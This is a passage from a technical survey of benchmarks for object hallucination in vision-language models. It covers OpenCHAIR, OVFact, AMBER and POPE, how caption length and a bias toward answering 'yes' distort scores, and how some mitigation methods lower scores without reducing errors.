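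nocaps-FOIL may not be neutral either. Petryk and colleagues chose the replacement words using the same kind of embeddings that ALOHa uses for matching, and skipped the closest words because these were often synonyms. This removed some of the cases where an embedding would have the most trouble telling a right word from a wrong one.

### OpenCHAIR

It is hard to find every object in a photograph, so Ben-Kish and colleagues started with captions instead. For their benchmark, OpenCHAIR, the language model Llama 2 wrote short captions that mentioned unusual objects, such as an emerald perched on a rock in a cave. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then made a picture for each caption. The researchers generated about 5,000 pairs and removed 3% by hand for poor quality or a mismatch between image and caption. The benchmark covers about 2,400 types of object, and 22% of them appear only once.

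The model under test describes each generated picture, and a parser extracts the concrete nouns from its description. For each noun, a language model reads the original caption and answers whether an image with that caption contains the object. The score is the share of "no" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers. It excludes objects with an uncertain answer, which were fewer than 2% of the total. *AdaIAT* (2026) still used the benchmark, on 2,000 images, to test a method for reducing hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

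BLIP, a captioning model, scored 2.3% on CHAIR-i and 19.2% on OpenCHAIR. The second number is not a sound estimate of *U*, because the pictures are synthetic and the reference for each is a single short caption. OpenCHAIR mainly errs by counting real objects as invented. An image generator asked for an emerald in a cave also draws the rest of the cave, and a captioning model that correctly mentions something else in the picture can get a "no". When the researchers checked a sample of decisions by hand, 42 of the 96 objects flagged in captions by BLIP-2, a successor of BLIP, were really there. Across four captioning models, this share ranged from 35% to 59%.

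### Checking objects against the image

OVFact, a metric by Wysoczańska and colleagues, needs no reference captions or labels. A language model, Gemma 2, extracts the objects from a description, and two vision programs search the photograph for each one. The first is a detector that accepts any phrase as a query. The second matches regions of the image to phrases, which helps with things like sky and water that detectors often miss. An object counts as real if either program finds it. OVFact combines the share of extracted objects that are real with a measure of how much of the scene the description covers.

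OVFact's weak point is its vision programs, which found 72% of the marked objects in DOCCI's human-written descriptions and 79% in those from Localized Narratives. If those descriptions were accurate, OVFact would treat about 28% and 21% of their objects as hallucinated. Wysoczańska and colleagues report that the programs have particular trouble with distant, partly hidden or very specific objects. A model that correctly mentions small details could therefore lose points under OVFact, whereas CHAIR would usually ignore them.

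### Similarity and the choice of a judge

Metrics that compare meanings also need a threshold for how similar two phrases must be to count as a match. In one HAT caption, the experts marked the table in "round wooden table" as an error, but ALOHa paired the phrase with "dining table" and scored it 0.74. In another, "cloudy sky" was correct but scored only 0.45 because the human captions had not mentioned the sky. Any threshold low enough to accept the sky would also accept the table. CHAIR-MEN, a variant of CHAIR introduced in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), also matches phrases by embedding and needs two such thresholds.

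ALOHa's one-to-one pairing also causes problems when the reference is short. Wysoczańska and colleagues point out that if a caption names more objects than the reference contains, ALOHa leaves some unpaired and ignores them. It pairs others with unsuitable objects, as in one of their examples, where "sunglasses" had to match "cell phone". In this case they tested ALOHa without human captions, a harder setting than the one it was designed for. But Petryk and colleagues also acknowledge that a poor reference makes the metric unreliable.

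The results also depend on the language model. In the dining table case, GPT-3.5 had added the table to the reference, a kind of error that affected about 3% of the objects it extracted. When Petryk and colleagues substituted Koala, an open model, ALOHa became much worse at separating captions with errors from captions without them, although its localisation accuracy rose slightly. The judge model in OpenCHAIR has an easier task, and Ben-Kish and colleagues found similar trends with a much smaller one. A company can also withdraw a commercial model or update it without notice, which makes older scores hard to reproduce.

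### Lowering the score without removing the errors

The formula for *R* treats the listed objects as a sample of everything a model names. That sample can be representative until someone changes the model's behaviour toward the listed objects only. Wang and Lai tested this with their method, CLOSE, which intervenes while a model is writing. When the model names an object on a chosen list, CLOSE asks the same model separately whether that object is in the image. It combines the answer with signals from the model's internal activity to estimate the risk that the object is invented. If the risk is too high, CLOSE deletes the text back to the object and bans the word, and the model continues from there.

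Wang and Lai ran Qwen3-VL-8B on 500 AMBER images and set CLOSE to reject the riskiest 35% of the objects it checked. They compared two vocabularies, AMBER's own list and a longer one that added 21,451 nouns for concrete things from WordNet, a dictionary database. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged every noun in the captions against the image in two separate passes, without knowing which version had produced the caption. The table counts an object as real or invented only if both passes agreed. "Listed" refers to AMBER's list, and the percentages are calculated from Wang and Lai's counts.

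| Objects that CLOSE checked | Invented, listed | Invented, unlisted | Invented, all | Lexical coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original captions) | 159 of 2,937 (5.4%) | 153 of 3,125 (4.9%) | 312 of 6,062 (5.1%) | 48% |
| AMBER's list only | 0 of 2,002 (0%) | 210 of 3,148 (6.7%) | 210 of 5,150 (4.1%) | 39% |
| With the added nouns | 2 of 2,313 (0.1%) | 7 of 2,042 (0.3%) | 9 of 4,355 (0.2%) | 53% |

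An incomplete word list does not always make the score misleading. In the original captions, the list covered fewer than half of the objects, but *L* and *U* were so close that the listed rate of 5.4% was a good estimate of the true rate of 5.1%.

Once CLOSE checked only listed objects, the error rate for those objects fell to zero, but the true rate fell only to 4.1%. Invented objects off the list rose from 153 to 210, an increase of 57 (95% interval 29 to 85). Wang and Lai attribute the rise to the model rewriting some rejected objects in words that were not on the list. The total number of invented objects still fell by a third, but a researcher who saw only the closed-list score would have concluded that the intervention had solved the problem.

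When CLOSE also checked the added nouns, the total number of invented objects fell by 97%, from 312 to 9. Correctly named objects fell by 24%, from 5,750 to 4,346, compared with 14% when CLOSE checked only AMBER's list. Invented objects fell by a much larger share, so the model saying less cannot alone explain the drop. The exact numbers depend on an AI judge, and the count leaves out about a quarter of the nouns, mostly because at least one of the judge's two passes gave an uncertain answer or classified the word as not an object. The passes agreed on 96% of the nouns that both classified as present or absent, but they used the same model and could share its mistakes.

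A smaller test with LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests that rejecting more listed objects can increase the total number of invented objects. On 100 images, CLOSE rejected either 30% or 40% of the listed objects it checked. The stricter setting reduced invented objects on the list from 4 to 3, but increased those not on the list from 25 to 33. These counts are small, only one judge labelled the nouns, and Wang and Lai had used the same images to develop the method.

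Ben-Kish and colleagues had found a milder version of the problem with TLC-A, a method that chooses among candidate captions using a model's confidence in COCO object words. TLC-A lowered BLIP's CHAIR-i from 2.3% to 1.9% but left its OpenCHAIR score at 19.2%. They had set TLC-A's threshold to get the best CHAIR results, so some improvement on CHAIR was expected. Their own method, which doesn't use a list, lowered OpenCHAIR only to 18.3%, a small difference for a metric that flags so many real objects as hallucinated.

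A longer word list would still miss some invented objects. After CLOSE rejected an object, models sometimes misspelled it ("banannas"), split the word ("hand bag") or switched to another language. Before Wang and Lai restricted the output to English, Qwen3-VL-8B named a rejected object in Chinese in 83 of its captions for AMBER's 1,004 images. An English word list of any length would have counted none of those 83 as errors.

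## Caption length, omissions and the hallucination rate

CLOSE removed some correctly named objects along with the invented ones. Any method that makes a model name fewer objects can lower its hallucination score without making it better at recognising what is in the image, because each additional object it names could be wrong.

### Why longer captions score worse

Suppose that a model names *n* different objects in a caption, and that each has the same probability *p* of being invented, independently of the others. The caption is free of errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

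*expected CHAIR-s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each object mention has an independent 5% chance of being wrong (*p* = 0.05), about 14% of captions that name three objects will contain at least one error, compared with about 40% of captions that name ten. The expected CHAIR-i is 5% in both cases because it is a rate per mention.

CHAIR-i is unaffected by caption length only if objects named later in a caption are no more likely to be invented than those named earlier. Suppose instead that the first object has a 1% chance of being invented, the second 2%, the third 3% and so on. CHAIR-i would then be 2% for three objects and 5.5% for ten, while CHAIR-s would rise from 6% to 43%.

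Real captions are closer to this second case. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, recorded where each object appeared in descriptions of 500 COCO images and found that hallucinated objects became more frequent towards the end. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports the same pattern. Models may name the large, obvious objects first and the doubtful ones later. They might also add objects that plausibly go with those already mentioned, which becomes easier as the preceding text grows.

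Zheng and colleagues tested whether length itself was responsible. In one experiment they cropped each image to about a third of its area, and in another they put two sentences about the image into the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the description. They attribute this to a model running out of objects it can recognise but continuing to write to make the description seem complete. The experiments measured the positions of the errors but not their number, so they don't show how much of the rise in CHAIR-i this explains. But the shift suggests that errors depend on more than the number of words already written.

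### Two similar prompts

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), which introduced POPE, shows how much a small change in a prompt's wording can matter. Li and colleagues gave five early vision-language models two prompts, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

| Model | Words (caption / description) | CHAIR-i (caption / description) | CHAIR-s (caption / description) |
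|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 / 98.5 | 14.8 / 30.2 | 25.4 / 76.8 |
| LLaVA | 64.3 / 90.7 | 10.5 / 18.8 | 32.7 / 62.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 / 45.7 | 11.1 / 18.2 | 15.0 / 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 / 116.2 | 6.7 / 9.2 | 9.5 / 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 / 7.5 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 3.7 / 3.4 |

mPLUG-Owl's results show both effects of length. Under the formula, its rates correspond to about 1.8 objects per caption with the first prompt and 4.1 with the second. An increase in either the number of objects or the error rate alone would have raised CHAIR-s to about 48%, but together they raised it to 76.8%. The calculation is rough because real errors are not independent.

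Li and colleagues point out that LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT swap ranks on CHAIR-i when the prompt changes, but the gap between them is only 0.6 points with either prompt, which could easily be chance. The reversal between mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA on CHAIR-s is clearer. mPLUG-Owl is 7.3 points better with the first prompt and 14.1 points worse with the second. Length does not explain all the differences between models. MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions, yet fewer of them contained a hallucination than MultiModal-GPT's, which were less than half as long.

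In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues found "no obvious correlation" between average caption length and hallucination. Their programs all wrote single sentences of about nine words, so length varied little and a correlation would have been hard to detect. Hallucinated objects appeared at the sixth word on average, but English captions often put their second object there anyway, so this is only weak evidence that earlier words triggered the errors.

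### A perfect score for saying little

Suppose a photograph shows a family cooking dinner and a model writes, "A person in a room, captured in a warm and natural moment." "Person" is the only word in the caption that is on CHAIR's list, and it is correct, so the caption scores 0% on both versions of the metric. A model that wrote a similar sentence about every photograph with a person in it would get a perfect score, but its captions would be useless as descriptions.

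The opposite strategy, naming everything, would mention every object in the image. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, therefore also measured recall, the share of the objects present that a model mentions. They fine-tuned InstructBLIP on two sets of example answers, one averaging 60.7 words and the other 5.4, and asked each version which objects were in COCO images. The version trained on long answers named an absent object in 76% of its responses, and the other in 9%. The version trained on short answers also had higher recall, 32% against 21%, so brevity probably doesn't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that the short examples kept to what human captions said about the image. CHAIR-s alone could not have shown whether the model had improved or was just saying less.

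### Coverage beside hallucination

AMBER, the benchmark on which Wang and Lai tested CLOSE, builds this second measurement into its scoring. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, had annotators list the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background such as floors, and also absent objects that a model might be expected to imagine. For one description, let *R* be the objects it names that are on AMBER's list, *A* the objects in the image, and *H* the absent but tempting ones. The four scores for descriptions are:

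- *CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|*, the share of named objects that are not in the image.
- *Cover = |R ∩ A| / |A|*, the share of the image's objects that the description names.
- *Hal* = 1 if CHAIR is above zero, and 0 otherwise.
- *Cog = |R ∩ H| / |R|*, the share of named objects that are among the tempting ones.

AMBER averages each score over all descriptions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that CHAIR on COCO instead pools the object mentions from all descriptions, so the two benchmarks' figures are not comparable.

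Suppose a photograph shows a table, a plate, a fork, a glass and a napkin. A cautious description that mentions only the plate and the glass scores 0 on CHAIR and Hal, and 40% on Cover. A fuller description mentions the plate, glass, fork and napkin but adds a spoon, which annotators had marked as likely to be hallucinated. It scores 20% on CHAIR and Cog and 80% on Cover, and counts as hallucinated under Hal.

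The 2023 results included similar contrasts:

| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 1.9 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 11.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 21.6 | 50.1 | 76.1 | 11.5 |

GPT-4V had the lowest error rate per object and the highest coverage, but more of its descriptions contained an error than Qwen-VL's or CogVLM's. An accurate model that says more can be expected to have a higher CHAIR-s, because each additional object it mentions is another chance for a description to contain an error. Coverage can also rule out omissions as the reason for a difference in CHAIR. Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl covered almost the same share of objects, but mPLUG-Owl's CHAIR was four times as high.

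AMBER's overall score averages 1 − CHAIR with a score for yes-or-no questions and leaves out Cover, so a model could raise the overall score by describing less. Cover is also a limited measure of quality, because it gives a floor the same weight as a person. Rohrbach and colleagues observe that people don't expect a caption to list everything in the scene.

### Combining the two in an F-score

An F-score combines precision *P*, here 1 − CHAIR-i, with recall *R*:

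*F-β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)*

*Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them* (Shi, Yang and Liu, 2025) proposes HAR, a score that combines precision and recall, because a model can otherwise get a very low hallucination rate by writing very short captions. Precision and recall count equally when β is 1, and a smaller β gives more weight to precision, and so to avoiding hallucinations.

The F-score solves the problem of the nearly empty caption, but someone must choose β. In the table-setting example, the fuller description scores 0.80 and the cautious one 0.57 when β = 1. The cautious description scores higher when β is below about 0.45.

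The choice of β matters for published results too. The method in *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-i from 13.3% to 7.3%, but it also lowered recall from 80.6% to 72.0%. Calculated from these figures, the F-score falls from 83.5 to 81.0 with β = 1 but rises from 85.4 to 87.7 with β = 0.5. Whether the method improved the captions depends on how much worse an invented object is than an omitted one. The F-scores are approximate because CHAIR-i counts repeated mentions and recall normally doesn't.

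### Comparing models at equal length

A third remedy is to compare models at the same caption length. It is hard to get equal lengths by asking for them: one prompt produced captions averaging 11 words from MiniGPT-4 and 97 from Gemini-Pro-Vision in tests by Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (2024). They used statistics instead. Twelve models each described 256 COCO images in response to 25 different prompts. For each model, this gave 25 pairs of average length and CHAIR score, through which they fitted a straight line:

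*hallucination rate at length ℓ = α + βℓ*

Here β is the slope, the rise in the rate for each additional word. For every model, the correlation with length was between 0.75 and 0.99 for CHAIR-i and at least 0.91 for CHAIR-s. Wei and colleagues could use the line to estimate each model's score at any length. The table shows seven of the twelve models, with their ranks among all twelve.

| Model | CHAIR-i at 20 words | CHAIR-i at 80 words | Rank at 20 | Rank at 80 |
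|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.4 | 10.6 | 1 | 6 |
| Lynx | 3.3 | 13.0 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen-VL | 3.4 | 9.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini-Pro-Vision | 4.3 | 7.1 | 5 | 1 |
| VPGTrans | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8 | 2 |
| LLaVA | 7.2 | 10.5 | 11 | 5 |
| Otter | 8.8 | 20.5 | 12 | 12 |

InstructBLIP's excellent scores in the two-prompt experiment came from captions of about eight words, and it lost its lead when other prompts made it write more. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between scores at the two caption lengths is only about 0.37, so no single ranking describes these models. The slope of the hallucination rate against caption length is also informative, and Wei and colleagues report it as a separate score.

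They also checked whether the results depended on the choice of prompts. With five prompts per set, Qwen-VL's average CHAIR-s varied between sets by 34% of its mean, but the estimate at a fixed length varied by only 5%. With three prompts per set, the fitted line was sometimes so poorly determined that the fixed-length estimate varied more than the average. For LLaMA-Adapter-v2, the estimate varied by 80% and the average by 32%.

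This stability shows that the method is reliable, but the estimates could still be wrong. Wei and colleagues preferred straight lines because quadratic and cubic curves gave less stable scores, but that test favours simple curves whether or not they are accurate. A straight line cannot hold for CHAIR-s at every length, since Otter's line would pass 100% at about 136 words. Some estimates are also extrapolations. Lynx ranks second at 20 words, although none of the 25 prompts made it write fewer than 35 words on average.

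Prompts that produce longer captions may also be requests for more detail, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of the request. Captions with the same word count can also mention different numbers of objects, since one model may fill 80 words with objects and another with remarks about the atmosphere.

### Do reported improvements survive?

Researchers often use CHAIR to test methods for reducing hallucinations. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, compared six methods that act during text generation, using three 7-billion-parameter models. Settings with lower CHAIR-s tended to have lower recall (a correlation of 0.73), and on AMBER, settings with lower Hal tended to have lower Cover (0.70). Their plots show only seven settings for each model (the original and the six methods), so these correlations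 are imprecise. Fazli and colleagues call the general pattern "risk suppression", but note that they did not measure grounding directly. Two methods, CAAC and CEI, were exceptions that reduced hallucinations while preserving recall.

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) retrained a few internal components of LLaVA-1.5-7B and added a penalty on object words whenever those components gave little weight to the image. CHAIR-s fell by 38%, from 37.0% to 23.0%, but the captions also shrank from 61.1 to 29.6 words and recall fell from 78% to 70%. The retraining encouraged shorter captions because it used short human captions as the preferred answers. Sandhu and colleagues then repeated the comparison with three limits on the number of tokens (words or word fragments) the model could write.

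| Token limit | Words, original / modified | CHAIR-s, original / modified | Fall in CHAIR-s | Fall in CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 / 27.9 | 28.0 / 21.5 | 23% | 15% |
| 80 | 60.8 / 29.6 | 36.5 / 23.0 | 37% | 31% |
| 128 | 84.2 / 43.7 | 51.3 / 21.5 | 58% | 49% |

The same method's measured improvement is therefore 23% or 58%, depending on how long the original model's captions are allowed to be. Even the 23% figure doesn't compare captions of equal length. The closest match is between the original model at 64 tokens, which averages 49.5 words, and the modified one at 128 tokens, which averages 43.7. Between these two, CHAIR-s falls from 28.0% to 21.5% and CHAIR-i from 10.7% to 9.2%. Some improvement seems to remain, but the CHAIR-i difference is within the original model's margin of error. In the main test, the penalty alone left the length almost unchanged and lowered CHAIR-s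 by 6 points instead of 14.

Word counts can also understate how many objects a method leaves out. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier method, VTI, lowered CHAIR-s from 53.0% to 36.0% with captions 18% shorter and no improvement in CHAIR-i. According to the formula, mentioning 18% fewer objects at the same error rate would lower CHAIR-s only to about 46%. Lowering it to 36% would take about 41% fewer objects, unless the errors were concentrated in fewer captions than before.

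Other improvements are harder to explain by shorter captions or omitted objects. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026) cuts every caption to its first 64 tokens before scoring and still finds a substantially lower CHAIR-s on four models, with an F-score at least as high. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026) reports less hallucination on AMBER with captions only 1.6% shorter. The clearest case is *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?* (2026), where LLaVA-1.5's Hal fell from 33.7% to 21.6% while Cover rose from 50.7% to 53.7%. The paper also treats a lower CHAIR-i as a sign that its method did not simply omit objects. This is weaker evidence, because CHAIR-i also falls when a model leaves out the objects at the end of a caption, which are more likely to be hallucinated.

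Shorter captions are not always more accurate. *BTS* (2026) tested a correction that compares a model's predictions with and without the image. The correction shortened captions by 16% but made CHAIR-i worse.

### Is length a nuisance or part of the behaviour?

A researcher who wants to know how well models recognise objects has good reason to remove the effect of caption length, since otherwise models that write short captions gain an advantage unrelated to recognition. But someone choosing a model to describe photographs will read its captions at their usual length, and so will see the errors that come with long captions. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which some visually impaired people preferred captions that covered more, while others preferred captions that were more often correct.

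Adjusting for caption length can remove part of what a researcher studying grounding wants to measure. If Zheng and colleagues are right, models invent objects when they continue past the point where they have recognised everything they can. A model that stops at that point is responding to the image, but a comparison at 80 words would give it no credit for stopping. Without the adjustment, however, a model that writes eight words about every photograph would get the same credit. Only the first model's caption length depends on the image, so it would write less about an empty room than about a crowded kitchen.

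## Yes-or-no questions about objects and the habit of saying yes

A benchmark can remove the effect of caption length by asking about objects directly. Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) after seeing how much CHAIR scores changed between two similar prompts. Each question has the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and the model has to answer yes or no.

### How POPE chooses its questions

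Li and colleagues took 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects, and wrote six questions about each image. Three questions name objects that the labels include, and three name objects from the 80 categories that the labels do not include. The benchmark has three versions, or splits, which share the same images and the same questions about present objects. They differ in how they choose the absent ones:

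- The random split draws three absent categories at random.
- The popular split uses the three categories that are most frequent in the dataset but absent from the image.
- The adversarial split uses the three absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image. A question about a snowboarding scene might ask about skis.

Each split has 1,500 questions with the answer "yes" and 1,500 with the answer "no". The popular and adversarial splits target mistakes that Li and colleagues had already found in captions. In four models, 42% to 55% of the invented objects in an average image came from the ten most common COCO categories.

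This design avoids several of CHAIR's problems. No program has to decide whether "orange" is a fruit or whether "vessel" is a boat. Every model answers the same questions, so a model cannot improve its score by describing less. But POPE keeps the list of 80 categories and the COCO labels, and it tests a somewhat different behaviour, answering questions about named objects rather than describing an image. Kaul and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 what was happening in a photograph of a man hanging clothes on a line attached to a car, and it did not mention a traffic light. When they asked whether there was a traffic light, it said yes and added that the man was near it.

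### What F1 rewards

POPE's main score is F1, with precision and recall weighted equally. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of questions about present objects that the model answers with "yes", and let *F* be the false-alarm rate, the share of questions about absent objects that it answers with "yes". With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the formula reduces to

*F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F)*

If a model ignores the image and says "yes" to a random share *q* of the questions, then *H* and *F* both equal *q*, and F1 is 2*q*/(1 + 2*q*). A model that tosses a coin scores 50, and one that always says "yes" scores 66.7, although both have an accuracy of 50%. A model that always says "no" scores 0.

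Several early models came close to giving a constant answer. These are the 2023 results on the random split:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.7 | 89.3 | 55% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.8 | 78.9 | 55% |
| LLaVA | 54.4 | 68.7 | 95% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.3 | 68.1 | 96% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0 | 66.7 | 100% |

Li and colleagues reported the yes rate alongside F1 and described the last three models as overconfident. mPLUG-Owl's F1 of 68.1 is only 1.4 points above what it would have scored by saying "yes" every time.

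The same habit undermines one argument for POPE, which is that it depends less on wording than CHAIR does. In the test supporting this argument, LLaVA received four versions of the question and four versions of the caption prompt. The standard deviation was 0.8 points for POPE's F1 score and 3.2 for CHAIR-i. But LLaVA said "yes" to almost everything, and its four F1 scores lay between 66.7 and 68.7. A model that always says "yes" would get the same F1 score for every version of the question, so the test would have been more informative with a model such as InstructBLIP.

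### Separating sensitivity from willingness to say yes

Signal detection theory treats the ability to distinguish two situations and the tendency to favor one answer as separate quantities. Engineers developed it for radar, where an operator has to decide whether a faint mark on the screen is an aircraft. If two operators see equally well, the one more willing to report an aircraft will catch more of them and raise more false alarms.

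The theory assumes that each question produces some amount of internal evidence that the object is present. This evidence varies from question to question and is higher on average when the object is there. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, one for present and one for absent objects, then the hit and false-alarm rates determine two numbers:

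*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. It is positive when the model leans towards "no" and negative when it leans towards "yes". A model that ignores the image has a *d′* of zero no matter how often it says "yes".

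*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models and published the counts needed for this calculation. It also corrected POPE's labels, but the counts below use the original labels. The two models are PaliGemma2-3B, a small model from Google, and InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, a larger Chinese model.

| Split and model | Hits (of 1,500) | False alarms (of 1,500) | F1 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
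| Random, PaliGemma2-3B | 1,195 | 10 | 88.4 | 3.30 | 0.82 |
| Random, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 1,439 | 107 | 94.5 | 3.21 | −0.14 |
| Adversarial, PaliGemma2-3B | 1,195 | 64 | 86.6 | 2.55 | 0.45 |
| Adversarial, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 1,439 | 506 | 83.5 | 2.16 | −0.66 |

On the random split, InternVL leads by six points on F1, but its sensitivity (*d′*) is slightly lower. The difference in *d′* is within chance variation, with a standard error of about 0.14. The models differ in their criterion. PaliGemma said "yes" only when the evidence was strong, so it missed 305 objects that were present but produced only 10 false alarms. With its own sensitivity and InternVL's criterion, its hit rate would be about 96%, its false-alarm rate about 6.5%, and its F1 about 95. The six-point lead therefore reflects InternVL's stronger tendency to say "yes". A developer who cares mainly about hallucination might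 prefer PaliGemma, which affirmed absent objects less than a tenth as often.

The F1 order reverses on the adversarial split. InternVL falls from third of the 17 models on the random split to last, while PaliGemma rises from fifteenth to fifth. Here the two models do differ in sensitivity, by about four standard errors. Their criterion values also change, but this could happen even if neither model's threshold moved, because harder absent objects produce more misleading evidence, which shifts the midpoint from which *c* is measured.

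In the 2023 results, MiniGPT-4's F1 on the random split was ten points above LLaVA's, yet both models had a *d′* of about 1.5. LLaVA's estimate is imprecise because the model missed only three of the 1,500 objects that were present, and *d′* assumes two equally wide normal curves, which is hardest to defend at such extreme rates. Even so, LLaVA's answers contained more information about the images than its F1 suggested.

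Knowledge of typical scenes can also raise *d′*, so a high *d′* does not establish grounding. This knowledge helps most on the random split, where the absent objects often do not fit the scene. The adversarial split makes it less useful by choosing absent objects that fit.

### Asking about every category

POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, but a typical COCO photograph contains only a few of the 80 categories. Kaul and colleagues removed this balance in POPE-C (short for "POPE-complete"), which asks the model about all 80 categories for each of the 5,000 images in THRONE.

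| | Precision, POPE | Precision, POPE-C | Recall, POPE | Recall, POPE-C | F1, POPE | F1, POPE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3 | 58.0 | 7.7 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 73.0 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.9 | 58.7 | 90.8 | 85.7 | 86.1 | 69.7 |

Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, depends on how many absent objects the benchmark asks about. Suppose a hypothetical model has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a photograph contains three of the 80 categories. If the benchmark asks about those three and three absent ones, the model gives on average 2.7 correct "yes" answers and 0.15 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. If the benchmark instead asks about the three present categories and all 77 absent ones, the same model averages 3.85 wrong "yes" answers, and its precision falls to 41%.

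Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. This is true of the number of errors but not of the error rate per question. LLaVA-1.5's precision and recall on POPE imply a false-alarm rate of about 20%. If the average image contains three or four categories, the POPE-C figures imply a rate of only 2% or 3%, because most of the added questions are about objects unrelated to the scene. But over about 77 questions, that rate produces about two false alarms per image, compared with 0.6 from POPE's three questions about absent objects.

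Which result matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a model whether there is a chair in the room usually has some reason to think there might be one, and this resembles POPE. A program that tags photographs by checking a long list of objects resembles POPE-C, which also removes most of the reward for always saying "yes". A model that did so would have an F1 of only about 7.

### Contrastive decoding and the yes rate

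Researchers have used POPE to test many methods for reducing hallucination, including a family called contrastive decoding. These methods run a model twice, once normally and once in a way that should make it hallucinate more, and then subtract part of the second result from the first. Before a model picks a word, it gives every candidate a numerical score. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), a well-known method from 2023, computes

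*new score = (1 + α) × score with the image − α × score with a noisy copy of the image*

where *α* sets the strength of the correction. The noise hides most of the visual detail, so the second run should rely more on learned associations. If the word "fork" scores highly with and without a clear image, the subtraction should reduce its advantage. Two related methods change something else in the second run. ICD adds a misleading instruction, and SID keeps only the parts of the image that the model considers least important.

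The original VCD results, as reproduced in *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), show a large gain in LLaVA-1.5's F1 on the random split, from 81.3 to 87.2.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that such gains have two causes unrelated to hallucination. The first is a shift towards "yes". With the noisy image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes rate on the random split fell from 39% to 28%, whereas the theory behind VCD requires the model to affirm more absent objects. Subtracting this tendency to say "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes", which raises accuracy on this split because the unmodified model says "yes" too rarely.

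To show that any push toward "yes" would have the same effect, Yin and colleagues built two sham methods. One adds a request to answer "yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table shows results on the random split. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and yes rate.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* |
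|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 39.2% | 76.3% | 2.1% | 2.75 |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 85.0% | 7.8% | 2.46 |
| Close cases changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 44.2% | 83.8% | 4.6% | 2.67 |

VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but the model said "yes" to almost four times as many absent objects. Hallucination increased by POPE's own definition, and sensitivity (*d′*) fell. The sham method had higher accuracy and sensitivity than VCD. When the model already tended to say "yes", VCD made it less accurate. On an adversarial split built from GQA, another image dataset, the yes rate rose from 54% to 63% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

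The second cause is how a model picks its answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, while sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities. Yin and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes" when asked about an absent cell phone. Greedy decoding always gives the right answer, but sampling gives the wrong one 8.8% of the time. Contrastive methods also discard every word whose probability is below some fraction of the top word's, often one tenth. Here that cutoff is 9.12%, which removes "yes" and makes the answer always correct, with or without the subtraction.

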